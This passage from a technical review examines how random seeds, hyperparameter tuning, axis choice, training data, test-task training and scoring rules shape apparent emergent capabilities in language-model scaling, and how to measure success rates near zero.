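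Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed that gave a nearly straight curve and another that gave a clear jump, with identical data and settings. Using the same seed at every model size doesn't prevent this, because the starting values a seed produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a larger one.

There was a real minimum size in the experiment, so luck doesn't fully explain the emergence seen there. No single-layer network learned to add longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers or, when depth was fixed, at two attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another) per layer. This minimum was smaller than the size at which a typical single run succeeds. A ladder with many seeds can show both the smallest scale at which any run has the capability and the smallest at which most runs do.

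The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the exact-match score with a continuous one, the highest loss on any one token of the answer, so exact-match scoring does not explain them either.

They could not afford to train dozens of large language models from scratch, so they approximated it. They took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They varied the share of MMLU questions and trained 80 copies on each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored close to 0% because they did not produce a valid answer option. With 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter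 version reached this level with 10% MMLU questions.

The training losses of the same copies formed a single smooth, nearly symmetric hump with no such split, so a developer watching only the loss would not have known that half the runs were failing the test. This approximation is limited because resetting a finished model's upper layers is very different from training a model from scratch, and the split mainly concerns the answer format. It is still unknown how often full training runs of large models split this way on harder skills. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* similarly found that the timing of capabilities varies between runs.

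Three seeds per size, as in Delphi, are enough to give a stable average. When van Adrichem and colleagues forecast GSM8K scores from small Delphi models, their mean error was 3.3 percentage points with several seeds and 10.2 with one. But three seeds are too few to reveal separate clusters of successful and failed runs. If half of all runs succeed, three runs will all have the same outcome a quarter of the time. If a fifth succeed, all three will fail about half the time, whereas ten runs would all fail only 11% of the time. Extra seeds are most useful at the sizes just before and during the jump. If a model of that size takes a tenth of the compute of the largest model, it can be trained with ten seeds for the same compute as one run of the largest.

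### Tuning the small models

Poorly chosen hyperparameters can also distort the results at the bottom of a ladder. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training and that training does not adjust. A bad choice makes a model perform worse than it could at its size. If this happens mostly to small models, the curve will start too low and climb too steeply.

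Lourie and colleagues found that small models are harder to tune than larger ones. They drew hyperparameters at random and measured what share of the choices brought the loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable value. The share was 7.9% for a model with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for one with 134 million. A 90% chance of finding at least one such choice would therefore require about 28 random draws for the smaller model and 7 for the larger.

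They then fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models of up to 268 million. With 4 hyperparameter settings per model size, no law was visible. With 16 it was still too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and only 256 gave an accurate estimate. Details that researchers have long debated, such as whether to include the embedding layer in the parameter count, made little difference by comparison.

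The paper shows that scaling laws exist even in models that train in under an hour on one graphics processor, and that earlier reports of small models being unreliable mostly reflect poor tuning. But the laws extrapolate badly. Independent fits, each based on 128 runs, agreed near the data but diverged farther from it because small errors grow with distance. The work also concerns loss, so applying it to capabilities requires assuming that models with equal loss have equal abilities. According to the paper, this probably holds only while the training data stay the same.

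This suggests tuning the smallest models much more thoroughly than the large ones when searching for jumps, which takes relatively little compute. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or about 65,000 at 4 million. Researchers who use an existing ladder of models can't retune it, but they can check whether its builders adjusted the hyperparameters for each size, as Delphi's builders did with a rule. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity they measured might be smaller under such a rule.

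### The horizontal axis

The same scores can look abrupt or gradual depending on the measure of scale on the x-axis. Early work usually used parameter count, which is adequate when every model was trained on the same amount of text, as in Pythia. It is a poor guide across model families, since a recent model with 7 billion parameters may have been trained on ten times as much text as an older one with 70 billion. The number of training tokens ignores differences in model size, so it is suitable only for comparing checkpoints of a single model.

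Compute combines parameters and tokens, and is roughly what a developer pays for. But the same compute can produce models with different losses. For example, 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP is enough to train the Delphi model with 6.7 billion parameters on 7 billion tokens, or one with 1.6 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens. If the ratio of tokens to parameters changes along a ladder of models, its effect is mixed with the effect of compute. Holding the ratio constant avoids this. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple used 20 tokens per parameter for their main ladder and trained other models at different ratios to measure the effect.

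Compute figures for released models are often outside estimates, and they usually cover only pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They leave out any reinforcement learning that follows, which may also use a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues give every model derived from the same base model the same position on the compute axis, although those models' scores vary widely.

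Plotting a capability against the loss shows whether it depends on how well the model predicts text, regardless of the combination of size and data that produced that loss. Du and colleagues (2024) reported that some capabilities appear only once the loss has fallen below a certain value. Within one ladder, this plot is a valuable addition to the plot against compute. If a capability jumps against compute but rises gradually against the loss, part of the abruptness came from uneven training. Losses are not comparable between ladders, because a loss on web pages and a loss on computer code are different quantities. Models may also divide the same text into different tokens, which changes the loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which gives bits per byte, avoids this last problem.

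A single average loss also hides differences between kinds of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with matched compute budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP to track how the gaps between kinds of test text change with scale. When loss is the axis, it makes sense to measure it on text related to the task as well as on the general mixture.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed an axis for collections in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They began with the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models, reduced these to a few numbers per model. Call one of them S. Within a family f, it rises in a straight line with the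 logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

Families differ in the slope θ_f and the starting level ν_f, so some reach a higher capability S with the same compute. The score on a new task follows a sigmoid curve as a function of S, and the same curve applies to all families. To make the axis easier to read, one can convert S to the compute that a reference family would need to reach it.

On this axis, several abilities that researchers had called emergent rose smoothly, and weaker models were enough to predict how stronger ones would do. Part of the gain comes from including dozens of models from many families, which fill the gaps that a single family leaves. Where one family might show only a steep rise between two distant points, the added models show how scores change in between.

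If one of the benchmarks used to build the axis tests nearly the same skill as the new task, a smooth curve shows only that two similar tests agree, so a designer should leave such benchmarks out. A designer also can't read the required model size directly from the axis, because two families can reach the same S with very different amounts of compute. If a developer has trained a model for the benchmarks, its S will be too high. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which evaluators use for frontier models, is also built from benchmark scores and has the same weakness.

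For a ladder of models, the best main axis is compute at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, with a second plot against the loss. For a collection of models, a capability axis usually gives a cleaner curve than compute, but it can't support a claim about the scale at which a capability emerges.

### The same test with different training data

The emergence point on GSM8K can move a long way when the training text changes. Delphi's accuracy rises above the floor only at around 10²² FLOP and reaches 25.9% at 10²³. Apple's models did far better with less compute. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much, or about 4 × 10²². The predictions missed by 5.6 percentage points on average, which was 9.7% of the true scores and implies that the larger models averaged about 58%.

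With a threshold of 50%, Apple's ladder had therefore passed its emergence point by 4 × 10²² FLOP, while Delphi had not passed its own at 10²³ FLOP.

The likely cause is the training text. A tenth of the tokens in Apple's mixture came from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of mathematical problems with worked solutions, which is close to what GSM8K tests. Delphi's mixture also includes some mathematics, in a collection of mathematical writing called ProofPile 2, but training on such writing seems to prepare a model less well for word problems than training on solved problems does.

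This comparison is weak on its own because the two ladders also differ in architecture, prompts and grading. For Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues used only the first 256 test questions and gave no credit for an answer without the benchmark's answer marker. In Apple's stronger control experiment, Krajewski and colleagues trained a second ladder with the same setup on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, at 44 budgets from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. These models stayed at chance on mathematics and code at every budget. Models trained on the richer mixture within about the same range were already above chance on GSM8K, as shown by their inclusion in the curve fit, which required a score at least 5 points above chance. On eight other tasks, mostly of general knowledge and language, the C4 models improved with scale as usual.

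The C4 ladder shows that models of this size cannot solve maths word problems after training on web pages, but somebody with only that ladder would have reported that no model of this size could solve them. Zhao and colleagues saw the same dependence on training data in miniature, when raising the share of MMLU questions in the mixture had much the same effect as using a larger model. A reported emergence point is therefore incomplete without the training recipe.

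### Released models and training on the test task

The models in a collection differ in training text as well as scale. Developers know which benchmarks buyers and journalists look at, and over the years they have added more exam questions, worked solutions and instructions to their training data. The models trained on this material also tended to be larger, so a reader who sees scores plotted only against compute can mistake the effect of the added material for an effect of scale.

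Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called this problem "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Such training makes comparisons between models unfair, although it breaks no rule and a developer who wants a model to be good at maths problems has good reason to train it on them.

They tested more than 50 open base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K, and divided them into those from before and after November 2023. They then fitted

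accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of guessing and C is the training compute. The constant c marks the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing, α is the slope after that point, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The key parameter, θ, is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and more than twice that on GSM8K.

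To correct for this, they gave every model the same training before testing it. They fine-tuned each one on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources for MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems with solutions for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, as expected if the newer ones had already had such training. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

They also produced the effect on purpose by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which then gained a lead over the rest that resembled the newer generation's. The question format mattered too. Newer models had no real lead on ARC Challenge in its usual form, which is scored by comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers. A lead emerged when the same questions were given in MMLU's style, with lettered options, and fine-tuning all the models equally removed it.

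The correction also changed the shape of the curve. Without it, accuracy on MMLU stayed at the guessing rate over a wide range of compute and then rose sharply. After fine-tuning, much smaller models scored above chance, and accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. As the amount of fine-tuning increased, the point where accuracy began to rise moved gradually towards smaller models. Larger models kept a steady advantage, but most of the abruptness disappeared.

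Fine-tuning may remove a jump because the small models already had the knowledge and lacked only familiarity with the test, or because it taught them the skill. For MMLU the first explanation is more convincing, because 100,000 questions can hardly teach a model the contents of 57 subjects but can easily teach it to answer with a letter. The Qwen copies that scored 0% because they gave no valid answer had the same problem. For GSM8K the second explanation is hard to dismiss, because 600,000 solved problems provide substantial training in mathematics. A jump that vanishes after such training was still a real difference between the models as released, and the uncorrected curve shows that difference. The corrected curve shows which models can acquire the skill with little extra training.

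Giving every model the same extra practice before testing removes differences in familiarity with a type of question and its layout, provided that this practice far outweighs what each model had before. A model that has already read billions of tokens of solved problems may keep an advantage over one that sees its first few hundred million during the added practice. Practice also cannot undo leakage, since a model that has memorised the test answers can still reproduce them afterwards. Other differences in the training text also remain, such as the amount of code or the quality of the web pages, so models trained on different text still don't form a series that differs only in scale.

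More recent models show the same drift, but its cause remains unclear. Zhang and colleagues fitted their upper edge to one period's models and tested it on the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old edge stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On a set of hard competition maths problems, newer models kept scoring above it. In a separate check, they found no clear evidence that leaked questions had inflated frontier models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. That leaves better training methods and more training on mathematics as explanations, and a collection of models alone cannot separate their effects.

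The correction also requires the model's weights, practice material that does not overlap with the test, and enough computing power to fine-tune every model in the comparison. An evaluator who can reach a model only through its developer's interface usually cannot apply it. In that case, task families with no public practice material, such as newly invented puzzles with generated questions, offer some protection for at most one generation of models, because no developer can have trained on them before they were published.

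## Choosing the score

The rule for marking answers can make steady progress look like a jump, even across models that differ only in scale. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that most published jumps arose this way, with too few test questions as a secondary cause. Their paper started a long dispute, and both sides offer useful advice on choosing a score.

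### How exact match produces a jump

Suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that the model gets each of them right with probability p. If success on one token does not depend on success on the others, then on average

exact match ≈ p^L

wrong tokens per answer ≈ L × (1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Probability p of getting a token right | Loss per token | Exact match | Wrong tokens per answer |
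|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86% | 0.15 |

Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes one fewer mistake per answer on average, and exact match rises by 14 percentage points. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the model again makes one fewer mistake, but exact match rises by 42 points. The number of wrong tokens is close to the token edit distance, which is the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the reference answer. A plot of edit distance can therefore show steady progress where a plot of exact match stays near zero and then jumps.

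To connect this with scale, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on these tokens falls as a power law. If the loss is a × C^(−b), where C is compute, then p is e^(−loss) and

exact match ≈ e^(−L × a × C^(−b))

On a logarithmic compute axis, a longer answer moves this curve to the right without changing its shape. Reaching a given accuracy with an L-token answer takes L^(1/b) times as much compute as with a one-token answer, a factor that *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) also derives. If b were 0.5, a five-token answer would need 25 times the compute. A designer can test whether exact match causes the jump by asking for several unrelated easy answers at once, which lengthens the response without making any part harder. If it does, the emergence point should move by about the predicted factor.

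Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. With p = 0.7 and five tokens, exact match is 17% under independence. It would be 70% if the model got every token right in 70% of its answers and every token wrong in the rest, and 0% if it made one or two mistakes in every answer. Mistakes probably start to cluster once a model has learned a procedure such as carrying, because it then gets whole sums right. Benchmark designers can test for this by measuring p and comparing p^L with the actual exact-match score. If the actual score is much higher, the model is solving some problems completely and failing others completely.

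GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest versions, which differ by a factor of 14 in compute. According to the formula, L × loss equals −ln(exact match), so the loss on the answer tokens must have fallen by a factor of ln 0.08 / ln 0.80, or about 11, whatever the length of the answer. A loss that followed a power law with an exponent of 0.05 would fall by only 12% over the same range. Exact match can explain why the smaller models' progress was hard to see, but not why the loss fell so quickly.

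### Rescored models and manufactured jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as the models grew, while token edit distance on the same outputs improved steadily. After generating more questions, they found that even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, was right more often than chance. Longer answers lowered exact match roughly geometrically and raised edit distance roughly in proportion to their length, as the formulas predict.

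This is good evidence that exact match hid some progress, but weaker evidence that the progress was smooth. OpenAI offered only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, so a sudden change between them would have looked gradual on the plot. Edit distance can also improve for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. A model that has learned only to write five digits will get at least one of them right by luck in about 40% of its answers, and will score better than a model that writes a word.

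The second test was a survey of BIG-bench. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for jumps with a formula that divides the overall change in score by the typical change between neighbouring models, and at most 5 of the 39 scoring rules showed any. They also used a list of emergent abilities compiled by hand by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 definition. Over 92% of the BIG-bench cases on that list used either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The researchers reason that if jumps came from the models, they should appear under any sensible score. But the 92% means little without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks used these two rules overall. If nearly all of them did, so would nearly all the tasks with jumps, whatever caused the jumps.

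A more direct check took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score:

Brier score = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

The sum runs over the options, pᵢ is the probability the model gives option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and a perfect answer scores 0. LaMDA's jumps disappeared with this score.

The p^L formula cannot explain jumps in multiple-choice accuracy, because the model makes only one choice. A question changes from wrong to right when its margin, the log probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option, passes zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a threshold turns a smooth change into an abrupt one. But accuracy over a benchmark jumps only if many questions pass the threshold at about the same scale. Suppose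 that the average margin rises from −2 to 2 and that individual questions' margins are normally distributed around it. With a standard deviation of 1, accuracy rises from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 4, it rises only from 31% to 69%. Plotting the margins can show whether the questions crossed zero together.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cut-off jumped. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but their scores jumped when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole group of images right. This proves that the choice of score can make gradual progress look like a jump, but not that this happened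 in GPT-3 or LaMDA.

The paper's wording became more cautious between the May 2023 preprint and the version published at the NeurIPS conference. A figure caption in the preprint states that the researcher's chosen metrics create emergent abilities, while the published version states that the choice of metric can explain them. The preprint also cautions against concluding that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

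### Wei's defence of exact match

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei replied that people often want exactly correct answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not help test whether a model can add. Researchers also work to improve whatever a benchmark rewards, so a score should reward the behaviour they care about.

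A program with one wrong character may be useless, so a jump in the number of working programs matters to users even if the model's error rate per character fell gradually. This is a good reason to keep exact-match scoring, although it does not show what causes the jump.

Wei's stronger argument is about prediction. A smooth substitute score would be very valuable if it could forecast a jump in exact match, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The 2022 paper had shown that loss improved among small models whose accuracy stayed at chance, but this had not helped predict when accuracy would rise. Wei asked whether researchers could forecast a large model's loss from small models and then convert the forecast into an exact-match score.

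*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) computed the probability each model assigned to the reference solutions to GSM8K problems. This probability fit the models' success rates more closely than compute did, and it gave stable forecasts over a long range.

Krajewski and colleagues tried Wei's proposed conversion from compute to log probability and then to accuracy. Their forecasts missed by 6% to 7% of the true score on average, against 2% for a curve fitted directly to accuracy. The direct curve, −ln(accuracy) = A / C^α, has the same form as the exact-match formula above. But they fitted this curve only to models that were already clearly above chance, so it forecasts how a capability grows after it has appeared, which is easier than predicting its first appearance.

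Wei also pointed out that performance on some tasks still improves abruptly under softer scores. On a task that converts words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink. Several partial-credit scores from BIG-bench rose sharply at the same scale as exact match. Wei answered the objection that a curve would look smooth with enough intermediate models by arguing that it would still have a long flat stretch from which nobody could extrapolate the rise.

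### Jumps that survive a continuous score

The most detailed evidence on Wei's side comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against training loss. On each dataset, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. Eight curves rose from the start. The other four, for MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, stayed at the floor until the loss on this training text fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

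To check whether the scoring rule was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, with two continuous scores. The probability of the correct answer also began to rise only when the loss passed the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this had nothing to do with knowing the answers. On a test with four equally common answers, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 indicate progress on the task.

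The same argument weakens the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues calculated the guessing baseline for the four rescored tasks and found that only the largest LaMDA model beat it. On that reading, the smaller models had merely become less confident in their guesses, and the ability still appeared only in the largest model. The calculation depends on their assumption that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options, which would explain why those scores were so low.

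Du and colleagues did not test a continuous score on GSM8K, so their evidence against a scoring effect covers only multiple-choice exams. The threshold they found on MMLU might also be the point where models learn to answer with a letter, since fine-tuning on other questions raises much smaller models above chance. Scores on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, improved from the beginning, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

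Later reviews mostly conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches this conclusion because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in the loss on single examples. Lourie and colleagues likewise write that choosing the score carefully can reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it.

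### From log probability to multiple-choice accuracy

Continuous scores differ in how closely they follow scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation of a multiple-choice score one step at a time, using five model families and twelve benchmarks:

1. Take the log probability that the model gives to the correct option, compared with every possible continuation of the text.
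2. Convert it into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, so that the options add up to 1.
4. Use these rescaled probabilities to compute accuracy or the Brier score.

After each step, they calculated the rank correlation between the score on each question and training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability. Converting the log probability into an ordinary probability didn't change the correlations, because it left the models in the same order. After they rescaled the probabilities over the listed options, only about 40% of the questions stayed above 0.75. The share was about the same for the Brier score and lower for accuracy. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

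The loss of predictability comes from the wrong options. Here is an invented question with four options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Log probability of the correct option | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Probability of the correct option after rescaling | 0.40 | 0.33 |
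| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct option twice as much probability, yet it gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option has risen even more. Predicting its accuracy would require forecasting the probability of each wrong option as well as the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but that the probabilities of wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct option. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

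The finding partly revises the advice from 2023. The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but it tracks compute little better than accuracy does, so a continuous score is not necessarily predictable.

A predictable score does not necessarily measure the capability. Log probability may track compute so well because larger models are better at predicting any plausible text, including the wrong options. Du and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that found smooth progress in log probability on almost every BIG-bench task. In that work, the wrong options also became more probable during training, and the gap between them and the correct options widened only near the end. A designer who plotted only the correct option would have seen steady improvement long before the models could distinguish it from the wrong ones.

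It is less clear how much the wrong options disturb the average over a benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that their effects do not cancel out, because accuracy depends on whether a particular wrong option overtakes the correct one. But when Krajewski and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to models trained with one recipe, log probability, loss and the Brier score each predicted benchmark accuracy closely, with an R² (the share of variation a fit explains) above 0.95. The problem therefore seems serious for single questions but manageable for averages within one ladder. Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations and did not test any forecasts, so their percentages are not direct measures of forecasting error.

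### Pairing two scores

Each of these scores has a characteristic weakness:

| Score | Result for a model that only guesses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Close to 0 for a long free answer | Gives no credit for partial progress |
| Token edit distance | A little under 4.5 for five random digits | Rewards answers that only look right |
| Brier score | 0.75 if it gives four options equal probability | Improves when a model merely becomes less confident |
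| Log probability of the correct answer | No fixed value | Improves when a model merely predicts text better |

A benchmark for emergent capabilities should therefore report two scores for the same questions. The main score should measure success as a user would judge it, which usually means exact match, accuracy or a working program. The second should be continuous and as close as possible to the main one. What to choose depends on the kind of answer:

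- For a short free answer, use the log probability of the reference answer, along with the token edit distance.
- For a multiple-choice question, use the log probability of the correct option and its margin over the strongest wrong option. Accuracy is 1 exactly when the margin is positive, so the margin shows how far a model is from a correct answer.
- For a long solution, use the log probability of a worked reference solution.

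Scores for options of different lengths need a correction, because every additional token lowers the total log probability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides this total by the length of the correct option in bytes.

Long solutions are the hardest case. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) found smooth progress at about 1 billion parameters by measuring the log probability of reasoning written by a much stronger model. Comparing model families seems to require more than this log probability. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave 18 reasoning models solutions written by stronger models and recorded 80 statistics about the 18 models' predictions, such as how often a model's top choice matched the solution's next token.

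On benchmarks left out of the fitting, a weighted combination of these statistics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true accuracy. The best single statistic, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54, and the loss on general web text reached 0.36. Patel and colleagues needed the models' accuracy on other benchmarks to find the weights, so the method only works when such results are already available.

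The second score is useful only if it is related to the main one. Plotting one against the other for models that already succeed sometimes can show whether it is. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) used this check on tasks in which models predict people's answers and choices, and required an S-shaped curve with an R² above 0.4. Survey data from 16 of 17 regions passed, but only 15 of 24 psychology experiments did. An R² of 0.4 is a lenient requirement, and a task that misses it needs a different continuous score. Even on tasks that pass, the relationship can fail to hold among very weak models, because log probability may not rank them correctly.

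If exact match jumps while the continuous score improves steadily, and p^L reproduces the jump, the scoring rule is enough to explain it. If both scores rise above their guessing baselines at the same model scale, the scoring rule is an unlikely cause, although the prompt or the training data may still be responsible. If only the log probability improves, the margin can show whether the model is getting closer to the right answer or just predicting text better.

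Designers should choose both scores before they see any curves. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. That could give nearly 90,000 combinations, and anyone who searches that many will find both smooth curves and jumps by chance. Designers should also publish the model's answers and the log probability of every option, so that others can apply a different score later. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore LaMDA in 2023 only because its outputs were available through BIG-bench.

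## Measuring models that score near zero or near chance

A continuous score can show that a model is improving before it gives its first correct answer, but it can't show that the model ever succeeds. Showing that requires a test with fine enough resolution. Resolution is the smallest difference in performance that a test of a given size can show, and in many benchmarks it is too coarse to distinguish a weak ability from none. Schaeffer and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3. When they generated more arithmetic questions, they found that its smallest version beat chance. Where extra questions are scarce or still not enough, evaluators can sample many answers to each question, fine-tune the small models on the task, or give them part of the solution.

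### How many questions are enough

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p. Its chance of scoring zero on n questions is

(1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries scores zero on a 200-question test with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the test needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000, questions. By the same arithmetic, success rates up to about 3/n remain plausible after n failures in a row, so a score of 0 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.5%.

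Those 3,000 tries could be 3,000 different questions or 15 tries at each of 200. If the model has a small chance of solving each question, repeated tries work just as well as new questions. But if it always solves one question in 1,000 and never solves the rest, a sample of 200 questions will contain none that it can solve 82% of the time, and repeating those questions won't help.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because the evaluator has to distinguish a small amount of knowledge from luck. Each answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p × (1 − p). The average of n independent answers has a variance n times smaller, and its standard error is the square root of that:

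standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A model that guesses among four options has an expected accuracy of 25%, with a standard error of 0.433 / √n over n questions. A score excludes guessing at the 95% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above 25%. For a score of 27% to meet this threshold, 1.96 × 0.433 / √n must be no more than 0.02, which requires about 1,800 questions.

| Questions | Lead over 25% needed to exclude guessing |
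|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 points |
| 246, the average for one MMLU subject | 5.4 points |
| 1,800 | 2.0 points |
| 14,042, the whole of MMLU | 0.7 points |

Even 1,800 questions are too few to rely on. A model whose true accuracy is 27% will score below 27% about half the time, and the evaluator will then be unable to rule out guessing. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 80% takes about 3,700 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this type of calculation, called a power analysis, to check whether a benchmark can test a given hypothesis.

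The evaluator also has to know what score guessing would get. A weak model that always picks option C will score the share of questions whose answer is C, so it helps to ask each question several times with the options in rotated order. Guessing can score above zero on free-response questions too. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model that always gives the most common answer in GSM8K's training questions gets 2.6% of the test right. No Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scored that high.

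### Sampling until the model succeeds

A language model can give a different answer each time, because it draws each token at random from its probabilities. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used repeated sampling to measure success rates as low as 1 in 100,000. In a pilot with four small models and two BIG-bench tasks, they found that the models answered most questions correctly at least once in 10,000 tries.

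Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, checks each answer as the model produces it and stops after r correct ones. If that took K tries, the estimated success rate is r / K. Easy questions end quickly, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones. They recommend an r of 1 or 2, and a cap of 10,000 or 100,000 tries so that a question the model never answers correctly does not run forever.

When r is this small, the estimate is too high on average, because a lucky early success raises it a lot. If the true rate is 0.001 and r is 1, 1/K averages about 0.007. An evaluator can avoid nearly all of this error by waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1) / (K − 1) instead.

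Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They assumed the same kind of law that links exact match to scale:

success rate ≈ e^(−c × N^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants to fit. They fitted the law to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the success rate of the largest model. They made one forecast from the average success rate over all questions. For the other, they fitted a separate curve to each question, also using the loss on the reference answer where successes were too rare.

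| Test | Measured | Forecast from the average | Forecast from single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and Emoji Movie asks which film a series of emojis describes. Emoji Movie was a standard example of a jump in performance, but its success rate rose smoothly once the test had enough resolution. The paper's headline figure, a deviation of 0.05%, is the best of the four results. On Emoji Movie, fitting questions individually made the forecast worse, and it was 19% too high. The forecasts also extrapolate only a short way, since the largest model took only about 2.5 times as much compute to train as the next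 largest.

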